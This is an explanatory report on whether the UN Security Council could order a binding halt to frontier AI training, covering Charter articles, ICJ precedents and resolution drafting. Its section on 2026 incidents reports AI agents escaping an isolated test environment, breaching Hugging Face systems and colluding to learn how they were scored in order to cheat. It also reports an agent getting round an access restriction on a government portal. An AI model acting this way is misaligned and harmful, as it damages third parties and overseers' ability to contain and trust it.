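# Using the UN Security Council's Binding Powers to Order an AI Training Halt

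## What is the Security Council, and what would a training halt ask of it?

The United Nations Security Council is the fifteen-member body with primary responsibility for international peace and security. It investigates disputes, imposes sanctions, authorises peacekeeping missions and, in exceptional circumstances, approves the use of force. *Security Council* (Mishra, 2026), an explainer from the UN's news service, describes it as the only UN body whose decisions bind every member state. The Council might be able to use this power to stop the training of advanced artificial intelligence (AI) systems in an emergency. For example, if one model showed a dangerous ability, a single vote might oblige every country to prevent anyone on its territory from training a larger one.

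### The Council and the General Assembly

China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States are permanent members of the Council. The General Assembly, in which all 193 member states have a seat, elects the other ten members for two-year terms. Candidates need a two-thirds majority in a secret ballot, and each region has its own share of the seats. The elected members in 2026 include Pakistan, Colombia and Latvia, which is serving for the first time. More than 50 states have never served, according to Mishra.

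Article 27 of the United Nations Charter, the 1945 treaty that founded the organisation, sets the Council's voting rules. Each member has one vote. Procedural decisions need nine votes from any members. Substantive decisions also need nine, but any of the five permanent members can veto them by voting against. Even when all five vote in favour, they still need the votes of four of the ten elected members.

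The Assembly is larger than the Council but legally weaker. Every state has one vote, none has a veto, and members may discuss any matter within the scope of the Charter. Apart from internal business such as the UN budget, the Assembly mostly makes recommendations, and those on peace and security need two-thirds of the members present and voting. When a question of peace and security calls for action, Article 11 requires the Assembly to refer it to the Council. Article 12 also bars the Assembly from making recommendations on a situation while the Council is dealing with it, unless the Council asks for them.

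In November 2026 the General Assembly's Second Committee, which handles economic questions, approved a Russian draft resolution on AI governance by 79 votes to 57, over objections from the United States and the European Union. EconoTimes' *UN committee approves AI governance draft after divided vote* (2026) gives the number of abstentions as 47, while Kommersant's *Зампостпреда при ООН* (2026) gives it as 42. The draft leaves out military uses of AI, and the full Assembly is due to consider it in December. If the Assembly adopts it, the resolution will be a non-binding recommendation.

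In Article 25 of the Charter, UN members "agree to accept and carry out the decisions of the Security Council". Norway.no's *Security Council* contrasts this with the work of the other UN organs, which make recommendations to governments. A state that ignores a binding decision breaches the Charter, while one that ignores a recommendation may face political consequences but breaks no obligation by doing so.

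Article 39 of the UN Charter, which opens the chapter on threats to the peace (Chapter VII), allows the Security Council to make either recommendations or binding decisions. A resolution that only urged states to pause AI training might therefore not bind them. Whether a resolution is binding depends on its wording and context, and lawyers disagree about how to judge this.

### What a training run is, and how to measure one

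A current AI model is essentially a very large set of numbers, called parameters. Training is the computation that sets them. The developer supplies text and other data, and the computer repeatedly adjusts the parameters to improve the model's output. A training run is called "frontier" if it produces one of the most capable models of its time.

Engineers measure the size of a run by counting arithmetic operations. One floating-point operation, or FLOP, is a single addition or multiplication of two numbers that may have fractional parts. For language models a common rule of thumb gives the total:

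operations ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens of training data

A token is a word or a piece of a word. The factor of six arises because each parameter takes part in about two operations when the model processes a token, and in about four more when the computer works out how to adjust it. Take a model with 500 billion parameters and 33 trillion tokens of data. The run needs 6 × (5 × 10^11) × (3.3 × 10^13) operations, or about 10^26, a one followed by 26 zeros. If 100,000 chips each complete 400 trillion useful operations a second, they finish in about 29 days. (These figures are illustrative and describe no particular model.)

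This measure appeals to people who draft rules because an official can estimate it in advance from the number of chips and the length of the run, whereas nobody knows for certain what a model can do until it exists. *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (Miotti, 2023) bases a draft treaty on such a count. States would prohibit AI systems above 10^24 operations and regulate those between 10^21 and 10^24. The 10^26 threshold in the example below is a hundred times higher than the one for Miotti's ban.

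Miotti treats the operation count as an imperfect proxy for capability. Better algorithms let developers reach the same ability with less computation, so the draft has its parties review the upper threshold at least once a year. This matters less for a halt of a few months than for a permanent cap. The definition of an operation can cause a bigger problem. Miotti defines a FLOP as an operation on 32-bit numbers, but developers now do most of their training arithmetic on 16-bit or 8-bit numbers, which take less memory and time. Read literally, the draft would not count most of the operations in a modern training run, and neither would a Council order that copied the definition.

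### Trigger, finding and halt

A capability trigger is a dangerous ability, defined in advance, that should set off a training halt if it appears in an AI model. A trigger finding is a named body's official statement that a model has that ability. A training halt is a legal order to stop, or not to start, frontier training runs above a stated size for a stated time.

The trigger for a halt has to describe an ability, because people fear what a model can do. The halt itself limits the number of operations used in training, because inspectors can count computation far more easily than they can forecast abilities. Somebody has to test a model and interpret the results before anyone can make the finding that triggers this limit.

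A halt in this sense would also let the company that trained the existing model go on running it, selling access to it or using it for research. Miotti's draft treaty would go further. It has states prohibit the deployment, possession and use of systems above the threshold as well as their development, and requires them to plan how to cut off access to a dangerous model already in service.

### Why look to the Council

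Writers on international AI limits often start from arms control treaties. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025), for example, presents the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty and the Chemical Weapons Convention, each with its own inspectorate, as the strongest precedents for enforceable commitments on AI.

But a treaty binds only the states that join it. India, Israel and Pakistan never joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty, and all three acquired nuclear weapons, though Israel has never confirmed its arsenal. Miotti's draft has the same limit, because its duties fall on "State Parties", each of which must first ratify the text. A country that stayed out could offer land and electricity to any company that wanted to keep training.

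A Council decision could make a halt binding on 188 of the UN's 193 member states whether or not they agreed to it, because states accepted the duty to carry out these decisions when they joined. They would not need to sign anything new. The other five states are permanent members of the Council, and any one of them could block the decision with a veto. The Council can also meet quickly. Article 28 of the Charter requires each Council member to keep a representative at UN headquarters at all times, and the Council can hold an emergency session at short notice, while a treaty can take years to negotiate and ratify.

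Some of the treaty-style proposals are still linked to the Council. Parties to Miotti's proposed treaty would report suspected work on highly dangerous systems to the Council. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) proposes an oversight regime that would attest to, among other things, the computation used in training and the completion of safety evaluations. Serious or repeated violations would go to a multilateral enforcement body. The proposal's model is the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the UN-linked nuclear inspectorate, whose board can report a state's non-compliance to the Security Council.

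### An invented example

In this hypothetical case, an international technical body tests a new AI model and reports that it can carry out AI research without human help. The model can choose a line of work, write the code, run the experiments and use the results to design a more capable successor. Governments had already named this ability as a capability trigger, because a model that can improve its successors might make progress faster than people can check it. The report is therefore a trigger finding. The Security Council then receives a draft resolution that would require every state, for six months, to prevent anyone under its jurisdiction, including government laboratories, from starting or continuing a training run above 10^26 operations.

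The draft does not accuse any country of wrongdoing. Private companies do most of what it forbids, and the Council would restrain them through their governments. It sets a general rule for all states, as a law does, but expires after six months, as an emergency measure might. To work, the order needs legal power, a trustworthy finding, enough votes and compliance.

The Council's legal power to order a halt is in question because a data centre on a country's own soil looks like a domestic matter. Article 2(7) of the Charter bars the UN from intervening in matters essentially within a state's domestic jurisdiction, except for enforcement measures under Chapter VII. To use that exception, the Council must first make a threat determination, which is a finding under Article 39 that something threatens the peace or has already broken it, or that a state has committed aggression. The NYU Center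 on International Cooperation's *Aware but Unwired* lists what AI means for such determinations as one of five gaps in the Council's handling of the technology. Governments also disagree about whether the Council should deal with AI at all. A joint statement on AI and international security, issued by Slovenia, France, Denmark and Greece on 31 December 2025, took no position on AI governance, and the Stimson Center's *The UN Security Council in the AI Era* attributes the careful wording to that disagreement.

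The finding has to persuade governments that stand to lose a great deal by accepting it. A state that must shut down its companies' most valuable projects will want to know who tested the model, how they tested it, and whether a rival influenced the result. The Assembly created an Independent International Scientific Panel on AI in August 2025, which is meant to give all countries the same evidence, but on 24 November 2026 Secretary-General António Guterres was still urging states to agree on common ways to evaluate and verify AI risks, in a speech to the Council covered in Xinhua's *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI* (2026). Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, had made a similar request at a Council briefing in September, calling for evaluation and verification systems that would let states assess frontier models and check each other's commitments,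 according to Zee News' *Too powerful, too intimidating*. The NYU Center on International Cooperation also lists the Council's lack of structured access to technical expertise on AI risks as a gap.

The two countries that dominate AI development, the United States and China, both hold a veto. The day before the September briefing, President Donald Trump told the General Assembly that he "rejects any attempt to construct a globalist scheme to control" AI, according to The Times of Israel's *AI chiefs warn UN Security Council of security risks*. Yoshua Bengio, the AI researcher who co-chairs the Scientific Panel, told the Council the next day that the dangers were "real and imminent". The United States would probably veto a training halt unless a finding like the one in the example changed minds in Washington.

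Compliance would remain a problem even after a successful vote. Miotti's draft treaty illustrates the arrangements a halt requires. States would declare the location and size of their large concentrations of advanced chips, allow checks for undeclared ones, and negotiate access for independent evaluators. They would also rehearse emergency plans for stopping a training run just before or just after it crosses the threshold. If the Council ordered a halt before these arrangements existed, six months would leave little time to create them. If a state kept training, the Council could use Article 41 of the Charter, which covers measures short of armed force, such as interrupting economic relations. Imposing those measures would take a new decision, which would need nine votes and again be subject to the veto.

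## When does a Council resolution bind states, and whom does it reach?

In a single resolution, the Security Council can give an order in one paragraph, make a recommendation in another, and record a fact in a third. Lawyers therefore consider whether each paragraph is binding, starting with four articles of the United Nations Charter.

### What the Charter provides

In Article 24, member states give the Council primary responsibility for peace and security and agree that it acts on their behalf, so a country without a seat on the Council can be bound by a vote it took no part in. The article also requires the Council to respect the Charter's purposes and principles, a requirement covered in the next section.

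Under Article 25, member states agree to "accept and carry out" the Council's decisions "in accordance with the present Charter". The last phrase could describe how states must carry out a decision, or it could limit the duty to decisions that themselves comply with the Charter. A government that wanted to resist a training halt would prefer the second reading.

Article 48 lets the Council require action from all UN members or only some of them. The Council could direct a halt at the countries that already have large data centres, although developers might then move their work elsewhere. Members must also carry out the Council's decisions through the international agencies they belong to, so they could not use another organisation to undermine a halt.

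Under Article 103, if a member's duties under the Charter conflict with its duties under any other international agreement, the Charter duties prevail.

### The Namibia test

None of these articles explains how to recognise a decision. The leading answer comes from an advisory opinion by the International Court of Justice (1971), the UN's main court, on what is now Namibia. South Africa had governed the territory since the First World War under a League of Nations mandate, a kind of supervised trusteeship. The General Assembly ended the mandate in 1966, but South Africa stayed. In Resolution 276 (1970) the Council declared its presence illegal and called upon all states to avoid dealings with South Africa inconsistent with that finding. The Council then asked the Court what legal consequences followed for states.

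The Court found no support in the Charter for the argument that Article 25 covers only enforcement measures under Chapter VII. Article 25 refers to the Council's decisions in general, and it is placed next to Article 24, outside Chapter VII. The Court added that Articles 48 and 49 already make enforcement measures binding, so Article 25 would be superfluous if it covered nothing else.

Another argument was that the resolutions only urged states to act. The Court answered that whether a resolution is binding must be decided case by case, based on its wording, the discussions that led to it, the Charter provisions the Council invoked, and any other circumstances that help to establish its legal consequences. The Court noted that the preamble of an earlier resolution on Namibia, 269 (1969), had referred to members' obligations under Article 25. It concluded that the Council had made binding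 decisions, even though the main paragraphs used the words "calls upon". These decisions bound every UN member, including any Council member that had voted against them.

The Court found by 13 votes to 2 that South Africa had to withdraw from Namibia, and by 11 to 4 that other UN members had to recognise that its presence there was illegal and avoid supporting it. Advisory opinions do not bind governments, although lawyers give this one great weight. The Court did not rank the factors in its test, so careful lawyers can reach opposite conclusions when a resolution's wording points one way and the debate points another.

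### Why Chapter VII is neither necessary nor enough

Under the Namibia opinion, the Council can bind states without mentioning Chapter VII. A resolution that cites Chapter VII may still not be binding, because Article 39 also lets the Council make recommendations. In June 1950 the Council determined that North Korea's attack on South Korea was a breach of the peace. But in Resolution 83 it only recommended that members help repel the attack, so a country that sent no troops broke no obligation.

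A training halt would still need Chapter VII because a data centre usually stands on a state's own territory, and a halt under Article 24 alone would conflict with the Charter's rule on domestic jurisdiction. That problem did not arise in Namibia, which was an international territory and not part of South Africa.

The verb at the start of a paragraph is usually the best clue to the Council's intention. The table gives a real example of each common verb.

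| Verb | Resolution | What the Council wrote, in brief | Legal effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decides | 748 (1992), on Libya | All states shall refuse permission for most flights to or from Libya | Binding |
| Demands | 2728 (2024), on Gaza | An immediate ceasefire for the month of Ramadan | Disputed, though the case for binding force is strong |
| Calls upon | 276 (1970), on Namibia | All states to avoid dealings inconsistent with the illegality of South Africa's presence | Binding, in the Court's opinion |
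| Urges | 1325 (2000), on women, peace and security | Member states to ensure that more women take part in decisions about conflict | Normally a recommendation |

Whether a resolution binds depends on more than its verb. In Resolution 269 the Council "decided" that South Africa's occupation was an encroachment on the authority of the United Nations, which described the situation but did not instruct anyone to act. "Call upon" is even less certain, because the Charter uses it both when the Council calls upon parties to settle a dispute peacefully (Article 33) and when it calls upon members to apply sanctions it has already decided on (Article 41).

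### The dispute over Resolution 2728

The UN Security Council adopted *Resolution 2728* on 25 March 2024 by 14 votes to none, with the United States abstaining. The Council demanded a ceasefire in Gaza for Ramadan, leading to a lasting one, and the unconditional release of all hostages. The paragraph containing these demands does not use the word "decides", and the resolution does not cite Chapter VII.

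The argument about its force began in the same meeting. The American representative called it a "non-binding resolution", according to the meeting summary by the United Nations (2024). South Korea's representative said it was not explicitly coercive under Chapter VII. Yemen, speaking for the Arab Group, welcomed the text but hoped it would be a first step towards "a binding resolution", which suggests that even some supporters doubted it was binding. But the ambassador of Mozambique, which had introduced the draft for the ten elected members, told reporters that all Council resolutions are "binding and mandatory", as Dawn reported. When reporters asked Britain's ambassador whether the resolution was binding, she replied that she expected all Council resolutions to be implemented. Russia and China disputed the American reading the next day, according to the headline of JNS's *Russia, China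 reject Washington’s view that UN resolution is non-binding* (2024).

US State Department spokesman Matthew Miller explained the American position in a briefing transcribed in Rev's *Department of State Daily Press Briefing 3/26/24* (2024). He meant that the resolution imposed no new obligations on the parties, unlike one that imposes mandatory sanctions. He added that it carried weight and that the parties should implement it.

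Justice in Conflict's *The Ceasefire Resolution at the UN Security Council* (2024) disputed the claim that the resolution created no new obligations. International law requires states to settle disputes peacefully, but once a war has begun, no general rule obliges the parties to stop fighting at a particular moment. A demand that they stop for the rest of Ramadan must therefore add to their duties. In Verfassungsblog's *Why Today’s UN Security Council Resolution Demanding an Immediate Ceasefire* (2024), the legal scholar Hannah Birkenkötter argued that the absence of the verb "decides" proves little, because the Council can decide to create a peacekeeping mission but cannot bring a ceasefire into existence by deciding that there is one. She added that the Court had treated "calls upon" as binding in 1971, and that "demands" is, if anything, stronger.

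These arguments are stronger, although the comparison with Namibia is imperfect. The Court could point to a preamble that referred to Article 25, and Resolution 2728 has no such passage. The discussions, which also count under the Namibia test, support both readings. Some of the resolution's defenders also claimed too much. In the United Nations' *Daily Press Briefing by the Office of the Spokesperson for the Secretary-General*, a UN deputy spokesman said that every Council resolution is international law, but states are free not to follow a resolution that only makes recommendations.

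No court has settled the question. The episode matters for a training halt because the state that denied that the resolution was binding could have vetoed it. A permanent member might let a loosely worded halt pass because it intended to treat the text as advice. The resolution would then be adopted without securing the obligation its drafters wanted.

### When a Council decision overrides a treaty

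Even if a resolution clearly requires a government to stop a foreign company's training run, the company may object that a treaty with its home country obliges the government to protect its investment. The closest precedent comes from two cases about the Lockerbie bombing.

In December 1988 a bomb destroyed Pan Am Flight 103 over Lockerbie, Scotland, and killed 270 people. Britain and the United States accused two Libyans and demanded that Libya surrender them. Libya relied on the Montreal Convention of 1971, a treaty against attacks on civil aircraft, which allows a state to prosecute suspects itself instead of extraditing them. In March 1992 Libya asked the International Court of Justice for provisional measures, temporary orders that protect a party's rights during a case. Three days after the hearings closed, the Council adopted Resolution 748, which ordered Libya to comply with the demands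 and imposed sanctions until it did.

The International Court of Justice refused Libya's request in the case against the United States by 11 votes to 5, according to the press release on the Court's *Questions of Interpretation and Application of the 1971 Montreal Convention* (1992), and did so by the same margin in the case against Britain (1992). The Court considered that the duty to carry out Council decisions extended, prima facie (on a first view, before full argument), to Resolution 748. Under Article 103, that duty prevailed over the parties' obligations under any other agreement, including the Montreal Convention. In 1998 the Court accepted jurisdiction over Libya's cases but left the effect of the Council's resolutions for a later stage. The parties ended the proceedings in 2003, so the Court never gave a final ruling on the point.

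The same reasoning would help a government facing claims for stopping a training run. Many investment treaties let a foreign company take the host state to arbitration if the state seizes its property without compensation or treats it unfairly. If a Council decision required the state to stop the run, Article 103 of the UN Charter would rank that duty above any conflicting obligation in the treaty. The General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade and the General Agreement on Trade in Services, which covers services such as cloud computing, have their own exceptions for actions members take under their Charter obligations to maintain peace and security.

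However, Article 103 applies only where obligations conflict, and a government can often both stop a training run and compensate the company. An arbitrator could therefore accept that the halt was lawful and still award damages. A government that closed foreign data centres but left domestic ones running could not use the Council's order as a defence either, because the order would not have required it to treat them differently.

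After the Gulf War, the Council decided in Resolution 687 (1991) that states must block any claim by Iraq, or by persons or bodies in Iraq, over contracts that the sanctions had disrupted. A resolution ordering a training halt could include a similar clause for AI companies. Without one, Article 103 would give little protection against claims under private contracts or national constitutions, since neither is an international agreement.

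Council permission also gives a state less legal protection than an order. In *Al-Jedda v. United Kingdom* (2011), Britain argued before the European Court of Human Rights that a Council resolution displaced the right to liberty of a man British forces had interned in Iraq. The court found that the resolution had not clearly obliged Britain to intern people without charge, so there was no conflict for Article 103 to resolve. A government that closed a data centre because the Council had merely encouraged it to would face the same difficulty.

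### How an order reaches a company

Articles 25 and 48 impose duties on member states, so an AI company cannot breach either article. If the Council ordered a halt, each government would have to find or create a rule in its own law that required companies to stop, and then apply it.

Some countries have general legislation for this purpose. Britain's United Nations Act 1946 lets the government implement measures under Article 41 of the Charter by issuing an order. The US United Nations Participation Act of 1945 also lets the president carry out such measures, but its wording focuses on economic relations and communications with foreign countries and their nationals. That wording poorly fits an American company training a model in Texas, so the United States might need to rely on another statute or pass a new one. Because both laws apply to Article 41 measures, the Council has a practical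 reason to cite that article, even though the Namibia opinion does not require it.

Private citizens may be unable to enforce a Council resolution in American courts. In *Diggs v. Richardson* (1976), a group sued to stop the US government from dealing with South Africa over seal furs from Namibia, relying on a Council resolution that called on states to avoid such dealings. A federal appeals court refused because the resolution did not give individuals rights they could enforce in an American court. Campaigners who sued an AI laboratory relying only on a Council order would probably lose for the same reason.

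The Council can sometimes address people and groups directly. The International Court of Justice considered this in its 2010 advisory opinion on Kosovo, whose leaders had declared independence from Serbia in 2008. The Court had to consider whether the declaration violated Resolution 1244 (1999), which had placed Kosovo under UN administration. It examined whom the Council had intended to bind, which it said must be established "on a case-by-case basis" in a passage quoted by Verfassungsblog, and found that the resolution did not prohibit the declaration. A resolution's wording can be an important indicator, according to passages in the University of Liverpool's *Gaza war*. Birkenkötter applied this reasoning to Hamas because the Council had addressed its ceasefire demand to "all parties" and only Hamas and other armed groups could release the hostages.

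On this reasoning, the Council could demand that a named AI company stop training. However, the precedents mostly concern armed groups and political leaders in conflicts. The Council also has no police force, so it would depend on the government of the country where the company trains its models to enforce the demand. Sanctions already work this way, with the Council listing companies and states freezing their money.

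### Non-members and Taiwan

Article 2(6) of the Charter requires the UN to ensure that non-members follow its principles as far as is necessary for peace, but those states never accepted Article 25. In the Namibia opinion, the International Court of Justice accepted that Articles 24 and 25 did not bind non-members, but it still expected them to help, partly because no state could treat South Africa's presence in Namibia as lawful. That reasoning is hard to apply to AI, because a training run above 10^26 operations would be unlawful only because the Council had prohibited it.

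Non-members have often co-operated by choice. Switzerland did not join the UN until 2002, but it applied the Council's sanctions on Iraq from 1990 under its own law.

Taiwan is the hardest case. It has had no seat at the UN since 1971, when the General Assembly recognised the government in Beijing as the only lawful representative of China. Its largest chipmaker, TSMC, makes most of the world's most advanced processors, including those that Nvidia designs for AI training. Beijing regards Taiwan as Chinese territory, and on that view China's duty as a UN member already covers the island. But Beijing does not control Taiwan's companies or courts. Under the Namibia opinion, a state's liability for acts affecting other states rests on physical control of territory, not legal title. The judges were writing about South Africa, but the principle suggests that responsibility for Taiwan lies with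 Taipei, which has made no promise under Article 25.

The Council would find it difficult to specify in the text whether the order covers Taiwan. China could veto any wording that treated Taiwan as a separate state, while an order to "all States" would leave Taiwan's position unclear. Taiwan might comply anyway. In 2017 it banned trade with North Korea in line with Council sanctions, although it had no seat and could not vote on them.

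A training halt would restrict the use of chips, not their manufacture, so TSMC's factories could stay open. Taiwan's absence from the UN would matter if someone trained a large model there, or if the Council also wanted to restrict the supply of chips. The Council could then act through member states. Nvidia and most of TSMC's other large customers are in member states, as is ASML, the Dutch company that makes the most advanced chip-printing machines. Their governments could control purchases and exports without any legal act by Taiwan.

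### Drafting the halt

In the invented example, the Council wants a six-month halt to training runs above 10^26 operations. A binding paragraph might read:

> *Acting* under Article 41 of Chapter VII of the Charter,
>
> 1. *Decides* that, for six months from the date of this resolution, all States shall prevent any person or body in their territory or under their jurisdiction, including their own laboratories, from starting or continuing a training run of more than 10^26 operations, counted at any numerical precision.

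A non-binding version could look similar at first sight:

> *Mindful* of its responsibility for international peace and security,
>
> 1. *Urges* all States, in accordance with their national laws, to encourage developers in their territory to refrain for six months from training runs of more than 10^26 operations.

The binding draft opens by naming the power the Council is using. This answers the objection about domestic jurisdiction, provided the Council has also made a valid threat determination, and it helps governments whose national laws refer to Article 41. The other draft mentions only the Council's general responsibility. The binding draft then creates a duty with "decides" and "shall", while the other uses "urges", which signals advice.

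The choice between "prevent" and "encourage" matters almost as much. A state that must prevent a training run fails if the run goes ahead, but one that must only encourage restraint can send its companies a letter and claim to have done what the Council asked. It would have little to breach even if a court found the paragraph binding. The phrase "in accordance with their national laws" weakens the text further, because a state with no law against large training runs could leave its law unchanged, whereas the binding draft would require it to change that law.

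The drafts also differ in whom they cover. "Any person or body" includes military and other government laboratories, which a government could interpret "developers" to exclude. The reference to jurisdiction can reach a company that a state regulates even when the company's computers are abroad. The words "at any numerical precision" prevent a developer from arguing that only 32-bit operations count.

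Negotiators might compromise on wording such as "*Calls upon* all States to prevent". The Namibia opinion would support reading those words as an order, especially if the preamble cited Article 25. A government that wanted to keep training AI models could cite the US position on Resolution 2728 to argue that the Council had only made a request.

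## Could AI training count as a threat to the peace?

The Council could order a binding halt of the kind drafted above only if it found a threat to the peace, a term the Charter does not define. Governments seeking this finding about AI training would have to argue from the Council's past practice and the little that judges have written about its powers.

### What Articles 39 to 42 allow

Article 39 covers threats to the peace, breaches of the peace and acts of aggression. AI training could qualify only as a threat, because the other two normally mean that someone has already used force. After finding a threat, the Council can use the articles that follow, which the United Nations' *Chapter VII* contains in full.

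Under Article 40, the Council can call upon "the parties concerned" to comply with provisional measures, which are temporary steps to keep a situation from getting worse while the Council decides what else to do. These measures don't affect the parties' legal rights or claims, but the Council must take account of any failure to comply.

Article 41 gives examples of measures without armed force, which are interrupting trade, transport and communications, and breaking diplomatic relations, but it does not mention a training halt.

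Article 42 lets the Council use force if it considers that non-military measures would be inadequate or have proved so, which means it does not have to try sanctions first. In principle it could approve a blockade of chip shipments or even an attack on a data centre. The Charter's drafters expected states to make troops available to the Council under special agreements, but no state ever concluded one. The Council instead authorises willing states to act, as it did against Iraq in 1990. A resolution that ordered only a training halt would not authorise any state to use force.

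### How much discretion the Council has

The fullest judicial account of these powers comes from a war crimes case. In 1993 the Council used Chapter VII to create the International Criminal Tribunal for the former Yugoslavia (ICTY). The first person it tried, the Bosnian Serb Duško Tadić, argued that the Council had no power to set up a court. In their decision of August 1995, the trial judges declined to review the Council's act, remarking that there were "few limits" on its Chapter VII powers. Two months later the appeals judges did review the act and upheld it.

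In that appeal decision, the ICTY described the Council's discretion under Article 39 as very wide but not unlimited. A treaty created the Council, so it has only the powers that the treaty gives it. The judges considered a threat to the peace "more of a political concept" than an act of aggression, but said that any finding of a threat must at least stay within the Charter's purposes and principles.

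The judges did not have to decide where that limit lies, because there had been a war in Yugoslavia and Tadić had accepted by the time of the appeal that the situation was a threat. Their comments on Article 39 therefore carry less weight than their ruling on Article 41, which decided the case. They held that the measures listed in Article 41 are only examples and that the article excludes only the use of force. If a criminal court qualifies, a temporary ban on large training runs probably does too. The judges also refused to test a measure's legality by its later success, so a halt would not become unlawful because some developer evaded it.

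Legal scholars disagree about how much the Charter's purposes restrict the Council. In *The Law of the United Nations* (1950), Hans Kelsen left the meaning of a threat entirely to the Council's judgment and held that its task is to keep the peace, which may differ from upholding the law. Later writers have looked for firmer limits. The Charter's purposes would do little to prevent a training halt, because the first of them includes preventing threats to the peace. A state could object that a halt would preserve its rivals' lead and so violate sovereign equality, although the Council often treats states differently.

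Peremptory norms, which states cannot set aside even by treaty, limit the Council more strictly but on fewer subjects. They include the bans on genocide, slavery and torture. In 1993 Elihu Lauterpacht, sitting as a judge in Bosnia's genocide case at the International Court of Justice, reasoned that Article 103 could not make a Council decision override such a norm. Bosnia was then under a Council arms embargo and said this left its people defenceless. Stopping a training run would not violate any recognised peremptory norm.

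Proportionality would matter more. Judith Gardam argued in a 1996 article that the Council's use of force must be necessary and proportionate, and Erika de Wet examined similar limits on sanctions in *The Chapter VII Powers of the United Nations Security Council* (2004). To be proportionate, a halt would have to be likely to reduce the danger and do no more damage than the danger justified. The six-month halt in the invented example has a good chance of meeting this test, since it has an end date and lets companies keep using their existing models. An indefinite ban on all AI research would be much harder to defend.

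No court has a general power to strike down a Security Council resolution, as the International Court of Justice acknowledged in its Namibia opinion. The Court still considered the objections to the resolutions in that case before giving its answer. The appeals judges in Tadić did much the same because they had to decide whether their own tribunal was lawful, though one of them, Judge Li, thought they had no right to. An arbitrator hearing a company's claim over a halted training run might also examine the Council's finding of a threat to the peace, but would probably defer to it unless it was plainly unreasonable.

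### How the idea of a threat widened

In November 1965 the white minority government of Southern Rhodesia, a British colony that is now Zimbabwe, declared independence to avoid majority rule. It had not attacked another country, but the Council found in Resolution 217 that the situation would be a threat to the peace if it continued. The Council asked states to break off economic relations, in wording that lawyers usually read as a recommendation. Oil kept arriving, and in April 1966 the Council found in Resolution 221 that the situation was now a threat to the peace. It called upon Britain to stop tankers bound for the port of Beira, by force if necessary. That December, citing Articles 39 and 41, it passed Resolution 232, which ordered all members to stop supplying Rhodesia with oil and arms and to refuse a list of its exports. These were the UN's first mandatory economic sanctions. Dean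 Acheson, a former US secretary of state, objected that Rhodesia threatened nobody, but the Council acted on the risk that minority rule would lead to a wider conflict.

The wording of Resolution 418 (1977) is closer to what a training halt would need. The Council determined that South Africa's acquisition of arms was itself a threat to the peace and imposed a binding embargo. But it made that determination in light of the South African government's "policies and acts", which included attacks on neighbouring countries.

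After the Cold War the Council began to describe threats more generally. In January 1992 its members issued a non-binding statement that instability could have economic, social, humanitarian and ecological sources, and that the spread of weapons of mass destruction was a threat to the peace. Two months later, and more than three years after the Lockerbie bombing, the Council imposed binding sanctions on Libya in Resolution 748. It identified the threat as Libya's continuing failure to renounce terrorism through concrete actions and to respond fully to the Council's earlier requests.

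The day after the attacks of 11 September 2001, the Council called any act of international terrorism a threat to the peace, without limiting the finding to one country. In Resolution 1540 (2004), it said the same of the spread of nuclear, chemical and biological weapons, citing its 1992 statement. It responded to both threats by imposing binding duties on all states.

In Resolution 2177 (2014), the Council found that the scale of the Ebola outbreak in West Africa was a threat to international peace and security. About 130 countries co-sponsored the resolution. But the Council did not cite Chapter VII, and its calls for governments to lift travel restrictions and send help were not binding.

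The Council was more cautious about COVID-19. In Resolution 2532 (2020) it considered the pandemic "likely to endanger" international peace and security, a phrase the Charter uses for disputes that states should settle peacefully. After months of argument between the United States and China, the Council demanded a ceasefire in the conflicts on its agenda and called for a humanitarian pause of at least 90 days. Lawyers can disagree about whether the ceasefire demand was binding, but the Council did not order any measures to control the disease.

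The Security Council has not adopted a resolution of this kind on climate change. In December 2021 Ireland and Niger proposed a draft that would have made climate-related security risks part of the UN's work on preventing conflict, but would not have required any country to cut its emissions. Russia vetoed it, India also voted against it, China abstained, and the other twelve members voted for it. Russia's ambassador objected to treating a scientific and economic problem as a political one.

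Where the Council took binding measures, it wanted to change the conduct of particular people, whether governments, terrorists or arms traffickers. In the disease cases, the threat was a virus, which the Council could not order to stop. Frontier training is like the disease cases in that nobody need intend harm. Its similarity to weapons proliferation is more useful, though, because a small number of identifiable organisations do the training and governments can order them to stop.

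### The incidents of 2026

Supporters of a threat determination could begin with the intrusion into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well its models could find and exploit software weaknesses. The models worked as agents, using software tools to carry out long tasks on their own. OpenAI had disabled some safeguards to measure their full ability.

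The agents were supposed to work in an isolated environment. According to OpenAI's technical report, they began reaching the public internet on 8 July, where they found login credentials that other people had exposed. Between 11 and 13 July they compromised parts of Hugging Face's systems, gained administrator-level access and downloaded four private code repositories. OpenAI detected suspicious activity on its own network on 19 July and linked it to Hugging Face the next day. By then Hugging Face had disclosed the breach. OpenAI had also missed earlier signs that its models were breaking out of their test environments, as Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) noted.

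METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, sent two staff members and a researcher from Redwood Research to OpenAI for six days. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that about 1,200 agents that were meant to be isolated from one another had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 of them joined the attack. They seem to have wanted to learn how the test was scored so that they could cheat. Some recognised that the attack was outside their assigned task and took part anyway. The investigators relied heavily on AI tools to read the huge volume of records, and said these tools were often unreliable. Checking OpenAI's own report was outside their remit.

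An incident in Australia had a clearer international element. On 18 June 2026, an OpenAI agent looking for information on public medicine spending got around an access restriction on a government health statistics portal and reached non-public files. TechRadar's *'This situation is obviously unacceptable'* reported that OpenAI discovered the breach on 11 August and did not notify the Australian government until 10 September, 84 days after the breach. The government said the agent had not accessed individual medical data. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese spoke publicly about the incident on the day AI company leaders briefed the Security Council. At that briefing, Yoshua Bengio called AI a threat that "does not respect the borders we defend", according to *AI leaders warn UN of security risks as systems grow more powerful* in The Indian Express.

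These incidents show that developers can lose control of AI agents and not notice for days or weeks, but they are weaker evidence for a training halt. The Hugging Face attack came from models that OpenAI had already built and was testing, and a ban on larger training runs would not have stopped those tests. To justify a halt, the Council would have to conclude that the next generation of models would be harder to contain or able to do much more damage.

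### Objections to a threat determination

A government that opposed the finding could point out that the attack involved no hostile state and perhaps no hostile intent. Adrien Carreira, who helped write Hugging Face's account of the attack, told Fortune (2026) that the agent "wasn't trying to break things". The NYU Center on International Cooperation argues that the UN's founders designed the Council to respond to identifiable actors whose conduct other states could attribute to them, whereas AI incidents often involve private companies and systems that outsiders cannot easily observe.

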